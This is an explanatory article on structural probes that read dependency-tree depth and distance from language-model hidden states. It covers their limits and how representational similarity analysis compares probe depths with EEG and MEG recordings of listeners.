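# Using brain recordings to test whether a language model uses the structure that a probe recovers

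## What does it mean for a language model to use a structure, and where does the brain come in?

A language model is a neural network that learns from large amounts of text to predict words from their context. Nobody gives it rules of grammar, but researchers can train a small second model, called a probe, to recover much of a sentence's grammatical structure from the numbers the network computes as it makes a prediction. The probe's success doesn't show whether the network uses that structure to predict words. Some researchers have compared the structure a probe recovers with recordings of brain activity from people who heard or read the same sentences. If the two agree, is that a reason to think the network uses the structure?

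### Dependency trees and depth

Linguists have several ways of writing down the structure, or parse, of a sentence. The one that matters most for probes is the dependency tree. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, define it through links between pairs of words. Each link runs from a head, the central word of the pair, to a dependent, which modifies the head or completes it. One word, the root, has no head. Every other word has exactly one, so a single path leads from the root down to each word. The depth of a word is the number of steps on that path. For "The dog walked in the park", the tree and the depths look like this:

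```
walked              depth 0 (root)
├── dog             depth 1
│   └── The         depth 2
└── park            depth 1
    ├── in          depth 2
    └── the         depth 2
```

The same tree gives a distance between any two words. "Dog" and "park" are two steps apart, because the path between them runs through "walked".

Adjacent words in a sentence can be far apart in the tree. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, a blog post that accompanied the first paper on the method, uses the example "The chef who went to the store was out of food". The words "the store was out of food" appear together, but the chef is the one out of food. In the tree, "chef" is one step from "was", while "store" is four steps from it.

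Some of these numbers depend on the convention used. The blog post's count of four treats "to" as the head of "store". The drawing above uses Universal Dependencies, where a preposition depends on its noun. Under the blog post's scheme, "in" would have depth 1, "park" depth 2 and the second "the" depth 3.

Depth also depends on how a listener interprets the sentence. Lyu, Marslen-Wilson and colleagues (2024) designed their sentences around this fact in *Finding structure during incremental speech comprehension*, the study of listeners' brains that comes closest to the question. After "The dog found", most people expect to hear what the dog found, and on that reading "found" is the root, at depth 0. But the sentence can continue "in the park was covered in mud". On that reading somebody found the dog, and "found" describes the dog and has depth 2. This is a garden-path sentence, one whose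 opening suggests a structure that a later word rules out. Such sentences are useful because the words heard so far stay the same while their depths change.

### Hidden states, layers and the direction of reading

Most current language models are transformers, networks that process text in a stack of layers. At each layer, the network computes a vector (a list of numbers) for every word, using information from other words. This vector is the word's hidden state at that layer. Much of the research on syntactic probes uses BERT, a transformer introduced at Google (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018). Its larger version has 24 layers and hidden states of 1,024 numbers. (It splits rarer words into pieces, each with its own vector.) The six words about the dog therefore produce 144 vectors containing almost 150,000 numbers, none of them labeled with terms such as "root" or "depth 2".

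Networks differ in which words can contribute to a hidden state. In OpenAI's GPT and GPT-2, a word's hidden state depends only on that word and those before it, and the network learns by predicting the next word. In BERT, it also depends on the words that come after. To train BERT, Devlin and colleagues picked 15% of the word pieces at random, replaced most of them with a blank marker, and had the network predict the original pieces from the surrounding text.

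As a sentence unfolds word by word, a left-to-right model gives "dog" the same hidden state in "The dog" and in "The dog found", so any change of interpretation has to show up in the states of later words. In BERT, the state of "dog" changes with each new word. Lyu and colleagues see this as an advantage because it lets them track how the depth of "found" shifts as the sentence goes on. They gave BERT the sentence in growing fragments, so no hidden state could draw on words the listener had not yet heard.

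As they acknowledge, the procedure is limited because BERT computes each fragment from scratch, whereas a listener carries an interpretation forward and revises it. Hanna and Mueller (2024), in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, go further, arguing that networks that receive context from both sides are not valid models of incremental processing, and they study only left-to-right ones. That objection is serious for anyone who wants to use BERT as a model of a listener. It matters less for whether BERT uses a parse, because a network could depend on a parse whatever order it took in the words.

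### What a probe is, and what EEG and MEG record

To build a probe, researchers run sentences through a trained network without changing it and collect the hidden states. They pair each state with a linguist's label, such as the word's part of speech or its depth in the syntax tree, and train a small model to predict the label from the state. Then they test that model on new sentences. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method, stresses that the network and the probe are trained separately and for different tasks. The most important probe for the comparison with the brain is the structural probe, which Hewitt and Manning (2019) describe in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*. They look for a linear transformation of the hidden states under which squared lengths approximate the words' depths in the tree and squared distances approximate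 the distances between words in the tree.

A probe that predicts parses is hard to tell from an ordinary parser. *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* (2021) distinguishes them mainly by the researcher's intent, which is to produce the best possible trees with a parser and to learn something about the underlying network with a probe.

The brain recording methods that matter most here are electroencephalography (EEG) and magnetoencephalography (MEG). Small currents flow in neurons in the cortex when they receive signals from other neurons. EEG measures the resulting electric potentials with electrodes on the scalp, and MEG measures the resulting magnetic fields outside the head. Hari and Parkkonen (2015) explain in *The brain timewise* that tens of thousands of neighbouring neurons must be active in synchrony to produce a measurable signal, and that each sensor records a mixture of several sources.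 Despite these limits, both methods track brain activity millisecond by millisecond. Researchers sometimes record EEG and MEG together, which is called EMEG.

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), the other common method, measures changes in blood oxygen. It locates activity far better than EEG and MEG do, but it is slow. *Interpreting and improving natural-language processing (in machines) with natural language-processing (in the brain)* (Toneva and Wehbe, 2019) uses fMRI recordings of people who read a new word every half second. The scanner took an image every two seconds, so each image spans four words. A parse can change with a single word, so the more precise timing of EEG and MEG matters more here than their less precise location.

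### Decodable, used, shared with the brain

Three claims about a parse tree and a network are easy to run together.

The parse is *decodable* to the extent that a trained probe can recover it from the hidden states. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) applies syntactic probes to more recent networks and reports that accuracy falls as linked words are further apart and deeper in the tree.

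The network *uses* the parse if changing the parse inside the network changes its output in the way the structure predicts. In the fragment "The dog found in the park", "found" is the main verb if it is at depth 0, whereas depth 2 means the main verb is still to come. Suppose a researcher alters the hidden states so that "found" moves from depth 0 to depth 2. A network that uses the parse should now give a higher probability to a continuation such as "was". This kind of experiment is called an intervention, and a probe alone doesn't involve one. Hanna and Mueller note that structural probe results show that researchers can extract structural information from a network, but leave open whether that information plays a causal part in the processing.

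The parse is *shared with the brain* if people's brain activity also varies with it as they read or hear the same sentences. This too can be true even if the network's output doesn't depend on the parse.

A probe can recover information that a network doesn't need for its task. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained a network to judge whether two strings of the letters "a" and "b" began with the same letter. They inserted a "c" somewhere after the first letter in a random half of the strings, where it had no bearing on the right answer. They then trained a probe to detect the "c" from the network's internal vectors, and it succeeded well above chance. Networks with smaller internal vectors retained less information about the "c" and did the task just as well, which suggests that spare capacity partly explains why the information was there.

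Ravichander and colleagues found the same with real sentences. Their networks learned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In one version of the training data, every sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not help with any judgement. A probe for tense reached 82.8% accuracy on a network trained on this version and 82.9% on one trained on an equally large ordinary sample. Guessing would give 50%. Much of this accuracy came from the ready-made word vectors the networks started with. With random starting vectors, the figures fell to 63.1% and 63.8%, still above chance and close to each other.

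The results of these experiments may not fully carry over to parse trees in a language model. The researchers made sure that the fact was useless to the network, as the "c" was for string matching, whereas grammatical structure can help a language model predict words. The blog post on structural probes gives an example. After the sentence about the chef, a story is more likely to continue with the chef stocking up on ingredients than with a trip to the next store because the first one was empty, and a network that links "was" to "chef" is better placed to predict this. But a network might also predict the likelier continuation from looser cues about which words tend to occur together. It is therefore plausible that a language model uses a parse, but this still has to be tested.

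### Why turn to the brain

A probe learns from a treebank, a collection of sentences with trees that people made. According to Jurafsky and Martin, annotators draw the trees by hand or correct the output of an automatic parser, and in some cases a program converts an older treebank that used a different notation. The most widely used English treebanks came from conversion. It produces only trees whose links do not cross, but some sentences need crossing links. In "JetBlue canceled our flight this morning which was already late", the last four words describe the flight, so the link from "flight" to them has to cross the link from "canceled" to "this morning". A converted treebank contains the wrong tree for such a sentence, and a probe trained on it learns the error.

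A probe's agreement with the annotation is therefore partly built in, because training selects the linear transformation that best reproduces the annotators' trees. But a probe can still fail. Hewitt and Manning found suitable transformations for BERT and for ELMo, an earlier network, but none for their simpler baselines, so the hidden states must contribute something. We cannot tell from a good score whether the annotators' tree correctly describes what the network contains or only correlates with it. Belinkov lists this as a limit of the method, since the researcher must choose the property in advance, usually from whatever annotated data exist, and may reach biased conclusions.

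Brain activity comes from a second system, and nobody fitted the probe to it. If depths from a probe track brain activity in people listening to sentences outside the treebank, fitting the probe to its treebank cannot by itself explain the agreement. This argument requires only a system that handles sentences successfully and had no part in training the probe. Toneva and Wehbe gave a bolder reason for turning to the brain, calling it "the only processing system we have that does understand language", but that claim is more contestable now than it was in 2019. The brain's independence is still limited, and it could match the network for other reasons, because people wrote the text the network learned from, people drew the trees, and the brain and the network receive the same words in any comparison.

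Most studies that compare language models with brains set out to learn about the brain rather than to test whether the model uses a structure. In their survey *Deep Neural Networks and Brain Alignment*, Oota, Chen and colleagues (2023) describe the field's overall aim as understanding the brain in computational terms, and they present interpreting the networks as one further use of the data. Lyu and colleagues, for example, wanted to know when and where the brain builds up the structure of a sentence, and they took their measure of structure from BERT. Before analysing the recordings, they checked that measure against statistics from large bodies of text and against how other people completed the same sentences. They then treated the measure as adequate in the brain analysis, which they did not design as a test of BERT.

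Toneva and Wehbe used brain recordings to interpret language models, and presented this as a reversal of earlier work. They reasoned that if a layer's hidden states predict the activity of a brain region, the layer and the region share information, so what neuroscientists already know about the region can help to interpret the layer. They also warned that a region may take part in several processes, so activity there isn't enough to identify which one is occurring. They therefore drew conclusions only where the region's function was well established, or where a known property of the words accounted for the same part of the signal as the layer did. In a trial run, ELMo's word vectors and the number of letters in a word predicted a common part of the MEG signal over the visual cortex, starting about 100 milliseconds after the word appeared. They concluded that the vectors contain information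 about word length.

That conclusion, like the claim that a property is decodable, is about what ELMo's representations contain. It does not address whether ELMo's output would change if the information about word length were removed. Treating a match between parse depths and brain activity as evidence that a model uses the parse structure requires an argument connecting the match to use.

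## How does a structural probe read a parse out of a network's activations?

A structural probe uses geometry to get from hidden states, which are lists of numbers, to a parse tree. It treats each hidden state as a point in a space with many dimensions, then stretches, turns and flattens that space so that the positions of a sentence's words reproduce its dependency tree as closely as possible.

### Depth as squared length

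A matrix B does the stretching and flattening. Multiplying a hidden state h by B gives a new vector Bh, which may contain fewer numbers than h. Hewitt and Manning built two probes on this operation, each with its own matrix:

```
depth probe:      estimated depth of a word              = ‖Bh‖²
distance probe:   estimated distance between two words   = ‖B(h1 − h2)‖²
```

‖Bh‖ is the length of the vector Bh, so ‖Bh‖² is the sum of the squares of its entries. The same B has to work for every sentence, and the distance probe has to fit every pair of words, including pairs with no direct link in the tree. This is a much stricter hypothesis than that the activations encode the tree in some form.

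The distances are enough to draw the tree, because any two words one step apart are linked. We need the depths to work out which of the two is the head, since the dependent is always the deeper word.

Hewitt and Manning found that squared lengths worked better than plain ones and left the reason open. Geometry explains part of this. Suppose a head has three dependents. Each dependent is one link from the head and two links from the other dependents. For plain distances to match these counts, the head would have to lie exactly halfway between every two dependents, which is impossible with three. Squared distances can match them if each link has its own direction, at right angles to all the others, and each word's position is the sum of one unit step along every link on its path from the root. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared distance between two words is then the number of links between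 them, and a word's squared length is its depth.

### An example with three words

Take "The dog found" on the reading where the dog finds something. "Found" is the root, "dog" depends on it, and "The" depends on "dog". Suppose a toy network has hidden states of only two numbers:

```
found = (0, 0)      dog = (1, 0)      The = (0, 1)

B = | 1  1 |
    | 0  1 |
```

Multiplying by this B adds the second number to the first and leaves the second unchanged. "Found" stays at (0, 0), "dog" stays at (1, 0), and "The" moves to (1, 1).

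| | True value | From the raw states | After multiplying by B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth of "found" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Depth of "dog" | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Depth of "The" | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Distance "found" to "dog" | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Distance "dog" to "The" | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Distance "found" to "The" | 2 | 1 | 2 |

In the raw states, "The" is next to "found", which gives the wrong tree. After the transformation, all six depths and distances are correct. In this example, one matrix happens to work for both depth and distance. Two dimensions are just enough, because an exact fit needs one dimension per link and the tree has two links.

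### Training and scoring

To find B, Hewitt and Manning start from a treebank and minimise the gap between the true and the estimated values. For a sentence of n words, the quantities to minimise are:

```
distance probe:   (1/n²) × sum over all pairs of words of  | true distance − ‖B(h1 − h2)‖² |
depth probe:      (1/n)  × sum over all words of           | true depth − ‖Bh‖² |
```

Both losses are summed over the sentences in the training set. In the toy example, the raw states have a distance loss of 4/9 (two pairs are off by 1, and the sum counts each pair in both orders) and a depth loss of 1/3. Applying B reduces both to zero. Training adjusts the entries of B in small steps to lower the total.

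The sentences came from the Penn Treebank's Wall Street Journal text, with trees in the Stanford Dependencies format. When BERT split a word into pieces, Hewitt and Manning averaged the pieces' vectors.

The distance probe is scored by building a minimum spanning tree from its estimates, which is the set of links that joins all the words with the smallest total distance. The undirected unlabeled attachment score (UUAS) is the percentage of these links that match the true parse, ignoring direction. The depth probe is scored by root accuracy, the percentage of sentences in which the word with the smallest estimated depth is the true root.

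| Source of the vectors | UUAS | Root accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None: link each word to its neighbour | 48.9 | 2.9 |
| ELMo's word vectors, no context | 26.8 | 54.3 |
| Untrained network on top of those vectors | 59.8 | 64.4 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0 | 86.5 |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8 | 88.0 |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5 | 89.4 |
| BERT-large, layer 16 | 81.7 | 90.1 |

The third row is the baseline, an untrained network that mixes information between words at random. It has learned nothing about grammar, yet a probe on it still finds the root in almost two-thirds of sentences. The probe's ranking of words by depth has an average rank correlation of 0.75 with the true depths, against 0.89 for layer 16 of BERT-large. Word identity and word order therefore predict depth fairly well. BERT's training adds about 22 points for links and about 26 for roots, but improves the depth ranking less.

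Hewitt and Manning also varied the number of rows in B, which sets the number of dimensions left after the transformation. Accuracy stopped improving at 64 or 128 dimensions, although BERT-large's states have 1,024. Fitting the parse of a 30-word sentence exactly needs 29. The parse seems to occupy a small part of BERT-large's space.

*Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) still uses the same distance formula and the same kind of loss, with 64 rows, but trains on the English Web Treebank, a collection of blogs, emails, reviews and similar text. Other work has changed the languages, the annotation or the geometry. *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models* (2022) recounts that a single linear probe recovered tree distances across languages from a multilingual BERT, and that BERT and ELMo scored better in most languages on Universal Dependencies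 trees than on a rival scheme. The second finding is slightly at odds with the 2019 paper, which favoured distances partly because they depend less on debatable choices about heads. *A Non-Linear Structural Probe* (2021) drops the restriction to linear transformations. Another variant measures distance in hyperbolic space, where the available space grows quickly away from the centre, much as branches multiply in a tree. According to *Probing for Constituency Structure in Neural Language Models* (2022), this variant reconstructs trees from BERT better than the original probe does.

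### Feeding in a sentence word by word

Hewitt and Manning gave their networks whole sentences, but a listener hears a sentence word by word, so Lyu and colleagues needed depths for each stage of hearing one. They trained a depth probe on each of BERT-large's 24 layers, ten times per layer from different random starting points, and averaged the ten estimates. Layer 14 had the best root accuracy, and they kept layers 12 to 16. They then gave BERT each sentence in growing fragments and applied the probe to every word of each fragment. "The dog found" gives a parse depth vector of three numbers, "The dog found in" gives four, and so on.

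The first three numbers can change from one fragment to the next, because each added word gives "found" a new h in BERT, and the same B then gives a new depth. In the toy example, suppose that adding "in the park" moves the state of "found" from (0, 0) to (0.5, 0.5). Multiplying by B gives (1, 0.5), so the estimated depth is now 1.25. The estimate need not be a whole number, so values between 0 (the dog finds something) and 2 (somebody finds the dog) are quite usual. Lyu and colleagues interpret movement along this scale as a shift in preference between the two readings.

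In a left-to-right model such as GPT-2, later words don't change an earlier word's state h, so they can't change its estimated depth ‖Bh‖² or the estimated distance between any two earlier words. If later words lead the model to revise its interpretation, a probe that estimates the depth of "found" from the state of "found" will miss the revision.

Applying the probe to fragments has a weakness, because its training and its root accuracy are both based on complete sentences. When "The dog found in the park" is read as meaning that somebody found the dog, the root has not appeared yet, so no word should have depth 0. A good score on complete newspaper sentences is therefore little evidence that the probe's estimates are sensible for fragments. This is one reason the comparison with people's own sentence completions is so important to the listening study.

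### How much does the probe itself contribute?

A probe learns from thousands of annotated sentences, so some of its success may reflect what it has learned about English rather than what the network computed. The blog post *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* makes the related point that a probe shows only whether a network encodes syntax in a form that this kind of probe can extract, not whether the network learned syntax.

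Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much of a probe's accuracy comes from its own learning. They give every word in the vocabulary a random label, so that "dog" might always count as a preposition, and train the same kind of probe to predict these labels. A probe can only succeed at this control task by recognising each word and memorising its label. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task, and a low value means that the probe has enough capacity to memorise arbitrary labels.

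On the first layer of ELMo, a linear probe for parts of speech scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, for a selectivity of 26.0. A neural network probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The two probes had nearly the same accuracy on the real task and differed substantially only on the control.

The results for syntax were worse. The probes had to identify each word's head, and the control task replaced the real head with the word itself, the first word or the last word, chosen at random for each vocabulary item. A bilinear probe, which scores pairs of words through a single matrix, reached 89.0% on real heads and 82.4% on the control. The one-layer neural network reached 92.3% and 93.0%, so it learned the arbitrary rule slightly better than English grammar. These figures depend heavily on training settings. With dropout, which randomly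 blanks out some of the probe's inputs during training, the bilinear probe's selectivity (the gap between its two accuracies) rose from 6.6 to 16.7 points, while its accuracy on real heads changed by only 1.4 points.

Control scores can also change the ranking of layers. With a linear probe, ELMo's first layer gives slightly better part-of-speech accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second has higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suspect that probes on the first layer rely on word identity, which is easier to recover there.

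"Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks" did not test the structural probe. Simple probes were the most selective in its experiments, which is encouraging because the structural probe is linear. But the paper's syntactic control can't show whether the structural probe is selective, because the control's random attachments don't form trees and so provide no tree distances for the probe to fit.

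Other researchers soon questioned the control tasks. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that they look nothing like language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in English, but the control task gives it a single fixed label, so the best possible model only has to memorise each word's label. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the hidden states. This measure reflects how hard the task is to learn as well as the final result. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that works by prompting the language model scored 74.48% on the control task, which made it the least selective of the probes compared, although other tests in the same paper had suggested the opposite. If a network already represents word identity well, any probe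 can easily learn random word labels from it.

Control tasks are still a standard check, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, presents them as one. Controls that target a specific confound may be more useful. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) concerns probes that predict whether copying a hidden state into another run will succeed. Success depends partly on the state's position in the chain of reasoning, so one control shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes outperformed this control. For the structural probe, the obvious confound would be the number of words between the two words being compared.

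### Nonsense words

A probe might also use the meanings of words to recover the parse. Anyone who knows the words in "The dog chewed the bone" can guess which goes with which, with little need of grammar. In *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, Hall Maudslay and Cotterell removed these clues by taking test sentences from the English Web Treebank and replacing ordinary nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with invented words that had the right endings. "The dog walked in the park", for example, might become "The florp drelled in the snave". The parse trees stay the same, so a probe that had isolated syntax should do as well as before.

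All the probes did worse. The structural probe's score was the rank correlation between true and estimated distances. The strongest simple baseline ignored the words and predicted the links most common in sentences of that length. BERT's lead over this baseline shrank from 0.078 to 0.037, and the lead of RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, shrank from 0.074 to 0.017. GPT-2's score fell to 0.580, just below the 0.584 that comes from linking each word to its neighbour.

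When meaning was removed from the sentences, the UUAS of a second probe, trained to get the whole tree right instead of the individual distances, fell by an average of 15.4 points across the three networks. With this probe, BERT still scored 20.4 points above the best baseline, so its states carry some information about structure that remains without meaning. How much remains depends on the probe and the score used.

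Hall Maudslay and Cotterell caution that the drop may reflect a failing of the probes, which were trained only on normal text, rather than of the networks. The networks may also process invented words badly because those words were absent from their training data. Still, the result implies that a probe's estimate on ordinary sentences mixes grammar with meaning. This is a flaw for most claims about syntax, but Lyu and colleagues wanted the mixture because they think listeners combine grammar with word meaning and knowledge of the world from the start. However, a match between their depths and the brain could then come from either grammar or meaning.

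The same paper points out how little the probes have to recover. A five-word sentence has only 125 possible trees if the links have no directions or labels, and some of these trees are far more common than others. Adding a direction and a label to each link raises the number to over a billion.

### Adding the direction and type of each link

A tree without labels can't distinguish "The cat chases the mouse" from "The mouse chases the cat". The depth probe supplies the direction of a link but not its type, such as subject or object. A linear probe called DepProbe supplies both direction and type. *Sort by Structure* (2022) explains that one matrix gives the tree, a second gives each word's label, and the links point away from the word most likely to be the root.

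Diego-Simón, D'Ascoli and colleagues (2024), in *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models*, did about the same with a single matrix. Their polar probe uses distance, as the structural probe does, and also angle. For two linked words, B(h1 − h2) is an arrow from one to the other. Training pushes arrows for the same type of link to line up and arrows for different types to stand at right angles. The average of the arrows for one type is its reference arrow. To classify a new link, the probe finds the reference arrow closest to parallel with the link's arrow, in either direction. Whether the two arrows point the same way or opposite ways shows which word is the head.

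A score on which 50% is chance measures how well the angles separate types of link. The polar probe reached 95% and the structural probe 74%. The raw hidden states, without a probe, reached 80%, so the structural probe discards some of the information about link types that they contain. On an untrained network the polar probe stayed at 50%, which is good evidence that the probe cannot produce the pattern by itself.

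In all three networks that Diego-Simón and colleagues examined, the share of links with both the right head and type peaked at layer 16, reaching 70.2% for BERT-large, 62.9% for Llama 2 7B and 60.6% for Mistral 7B. Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B are left-to-right models from 2023 with about twenty times as many parameters as BERT-large. In a left-to-right model, the state of an early word contains nothing about the words that follow it, which makes the lower scores less surprising. The polar probe matched the structural probe on UUAS.

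### Distance, depth and surprisal

An average score doesn't show which links a probe gets wrong. Several members of the same group studied these errors in *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, using both probes, the same three networks, and 80,000 artificial sentences in which they could vary one property at a time.

The number of words between two linked words affected the probes' accuracy most. Separating a subject from its verb with adverbs, as in "The mouse quickly and silently moves", lowered accuracy on that link by 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1 at a distance of only three words. Depth had a similar effect in tests that kept the subject right next to its verb and added layers of embedding. In natural text, the trained probes did no better than the raw hidden states on links whose head was at depth 10.

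The probe's accuracy depends more on the distance between a subject and its verb than on how deeply the pair is embedded. In "The mouse that the cat that the fox protects chases moves", "fox" and "protects" are the deepest subject-verb pair but also the closest, and the probe does better on pairs like this than on the outer ones. People find that sentence nearly impossible to understand, but they easily understand sentences such as "the keys to the cabinet are big", on which the probe often fails. It tends to link the verb to the nearer noun as well as to the real subject, and wrong parses outnumber right ones. The error is more common when both nouns agree with the verb in number. BERT-large makes it less often than the left-to-right models do.

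The original 2019 blog post had shown better results. It presented four sentences with more and more nouns between subject and verb, and in BERT-large the subject and verb stayed close together in all of them, though the post said the trees were not fully correct. These examples showed that the probe can link a subject to a distant verb, but it took a much larger set to show how often it fails to do so.

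Surprisal, a measure of how unexpected a word is in context, made little difference to the probes' accuracy. The paper interprets this as evidence that the probes should cope with nonsensical sentences. This seems to conflict with the nonsense-word results, but the two may be compatible, because an unexpected real word still has a part of speech and words it usually appears with, while an invented word has neither. The finding also covers only accuracy. A probe could be equally accurate on expected and unexpected words while its depth estimates still rise or fall with surprisal, which would matter for any comparison with the brain.

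It isn't clear where the errors come from. Most links in the training data join neighbouring words, which biases the probe towards short links. The network may also store the tree in a curved arrangement that no linear probe can flatten without distortion, or it may not represent the tree accurately at all. The sentences from the listening study have the same difficult structure. In "The dog found in the park was covered in mud", the subject is five words before "was", and another singular noun, "park", comes right before the verb. The tests that revealed the errors scored links rather than depths, so they don't show that the depth estimates for such sentences are wrong, but they are a reason not to infer from root accuracy on newspaper text that the estimates are right.

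## How is a parse measure compared with brain activity over time?

A structural probe assigns a depth to each word of a sentence, and an EMEG recording contains readings from several hundred sensors, many times a second. No sensor corresponds to depth, and no theory predicts how strong a signal a word at depth 2 should produce. One way to compare the two is to convert each into a table of dissimilarities.

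### Comparing dissimilarities instead of activity

*Representational similarity analysis* (Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini, 2008) proposed the method of the same name, RSA, for testing computational models against brain data. Comparing a model and a brain directly requires deciding which unit of the model corresponds to which neuron or sensor. The same problem arises when comparing two people, two species or two recording methods. RSA avoids it by measuring how much each system's responses differ between pairs of stimuli, then comparing those differences across systems.

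A representational dissimilarity matrix (RDM) is a table with a row and a column for every stimulus. Each cell holds the dissimilarity between one pair of stimuli. Two RDMs for the same sentences have the same size, whatever units they were computed from, so researchers can correlate them cell by cell. For n sentences there are n(n − 1)/2 different pairs, so four sentences give 6 pairs and 120 give 7,140.

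### Building the two tables

For the model RDM, the simplest case is one number per sentence, such as the estimated depth of the first verb. The dissimilarity of two sentences is then the absolute difference between their numbers. For a whole parse depth vector, Lyu and colleagues used the cosine distance, which depends on the angle between two vectors:

```
cosine distance = 1 − (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)
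```

In "The dog found", the depths are (2, 1, 0) if the dog finds something and (2, 1, 2) if somebody finds the dog. The dot product of these vectors is 5 and their lengths are √5 and 3, so the cosine distance is about 0.25. Doubling every depth in a sentence would not change its cosine distance to any other sentence, because only the relative sizes of the depths matter. The vectors must also have the same number of entries, so the comparison works best for sentences built on the same pattern of words.

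To build the neural RDM, researchers first align the recordings to the onset of a particular word, since that word arrives at a different moment in each sentence. For each sentence, they then combine the estimated activity at all the points in a small patch of cortex during a short time window into one list, the activity pattern. They commonly measure the dissimilarity of two patterns as 1 − r, where r is the patterns' Pearson correlation.

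*A Python Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (van den Bosch, Golan and colleagues, 2025) describes two properties of this measure. It removes the average level and overall strength of each pattern, so if deeper verbs only made a whole patch more active, the measure would not detect this. Also, two patterns of pure noise have an r near 0, so their dissimilarity is large, about 1, even though nothing distinguishes the two sentences.

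Depths change as a sentence grows, so each fragment needs its own model RDM. The depths for "The dog found" are paired with the recordings that start at "found", and those for "The dog found in" with the recordings that start at "in".

### An example with four sentences

Suppose the verbs of four sentences have estimated depths of 0.2, 0.7, 1.5 and 1.9. The neural dissimilarities below are invented.

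| Pair of sentences | Difference in depth | Rank | Neural dissimilarity | Rank | Difference in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.30 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 3 | 1.3 | 5 | 0.60 | 4 | 1 |
| 1 and 4 | 1.7 | 6 | 0.75 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.8 | 3 | 0.50 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 and 4 | 1.2 | 4 | 0.65 | 5 | −1 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.35 | 2 | −1 |

There is no reason to expect neural dissimilarity to grow in exact proportion to the difference in depth, so researchers usually compare the ranks. Spearman's rank correlation, rho, is 1 when the two orders agree completely. With six pairs and squared rank differences that sum to 4:

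```
rho = 1 − (6 × 4) / (6 × (6² − 1)) = 1 − 24/210 = 0.886
```

The formula assumes that no two pairs tie. Van den Bosch and colleagues recommend a variant of Spearman's rho because the standard version favours models that predict many ties. This bias matters little for a probe's continuous depths, which seldom tie, but it would matter for the whole-number depths in an annotator's tree. If every verb has depth 0 or 2, for example, the model RDM contains only two different values.

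### Removing a rival measure

Depth might correlate with brain activity only because some other property of the sentences varies with depth. If researchers can measure that property, they can build a third RDM from it and compute a partial correlation. This is the correlation between the depth RDM (D) and the neural RDM (N) that remains after they subtract what the rival RDM (R) predicts in each:

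```
partial rho = (ρDN − ρDR × ρNR) / √((1 − ρDR²)(1 − ρNR²))
```

Two invented alternative measures for the same four sentences are the difference in meaning between the verbs and the difference in their surprisal.

| Rival | Dissimilarity for pairs 12, 13, 14, 23, 24, 34 | Rho with depth | Rho with neural RDM | Partial rho for depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning | 0.10, 0.50, 0.60, 0.30, 0.40, 0.20 | 0.943 | 0.943 | −0.03 |
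| Surprisal | 1.0, 4.5, 3.0, 3.5, 2.0, 1.5 | 0.657 | 0.543 | 0.84 |

Depth keeps nearly all of its correlation of 0.886 after controlling for surprisal, but none after controlling for meaning. The brain activity could still be related to depth, because depth and meaning are too closely related in these sentences to separate their effects. Separating them would require new sentences in which depth and meaning vary independently.

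A positive partial correlation isn't conclusive either. If a rival factor is measured poorly, controlling for it removes only some of its influence, and the rest can still look like an effect of depth. Researchers can also control only for the rival factors they have thought of. Lyu and colleagues, for instance, controlled for how other people had completed the same sentences.

### From sensors to places on the cortex

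The "activity in a patch of cortex" is an estimate, because each sensor picks up a mixture of sources. Researchers make this estimate through source localisation. They first use an MRI scan of the person's head to calculate what each sensor would register if a given point on the cortex were active. They then look for a pattern of cortical activity that would produce the readings they recorded.

Lyu and colleagues estimated activity at 8,196 points on the cortex from 376 sensors, so many patterns of activity could explain the same readings. They used a minimum-norm method, which selects the pattern with the smallest sum of squared activity among those that explain the readings well.

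This choice spreads activity out. Suppose one sensor is equally sensitive to two neighbouring points and reads 2. If the true activity is 2 at the first point and 0 at the second, the sum of squares is 4. An activity of 1 at each point would give the same reading with a sum of squares of only 2, so the minimum-norm estimate puts half of the activity in the wrong place. Using several hundred sensors reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, and van den Bosch and colleagues note that source estimates at different points are strongly correlated. A match in one patch of cortex may therefore come from activity outside it.

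### Searching across the cortex and over time

Researchers often don't know in advance where or when a parse measure should match brain activity, so they use a searchlight, which repeats the comparison at many places and times. They centre a small patch on each point of the cortex and slide a short time window along the recording. For each patch and time window, they compute a neural RDM and a rho. This produces a map for each participant of how well the model RDM fits at each place and time.

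Researchers choose the size of the searchlight, and a larger one takes in more signal but blurs the result. Lyu and colleagues used patches with a radius of 10 millimetres and windows of 60 milliseconds. An example in the documentation of *MNE-RSA* (van Vliet, 2025), a software package for this kind of analysis, uses a radius of 20 millimetres and a window that extends 50 milliseconds to either side of its centre. Even a 60-millisecond window includes activity from up to 30 milliseconds after its centre, so a match can appear slightly before the activity that produces it.

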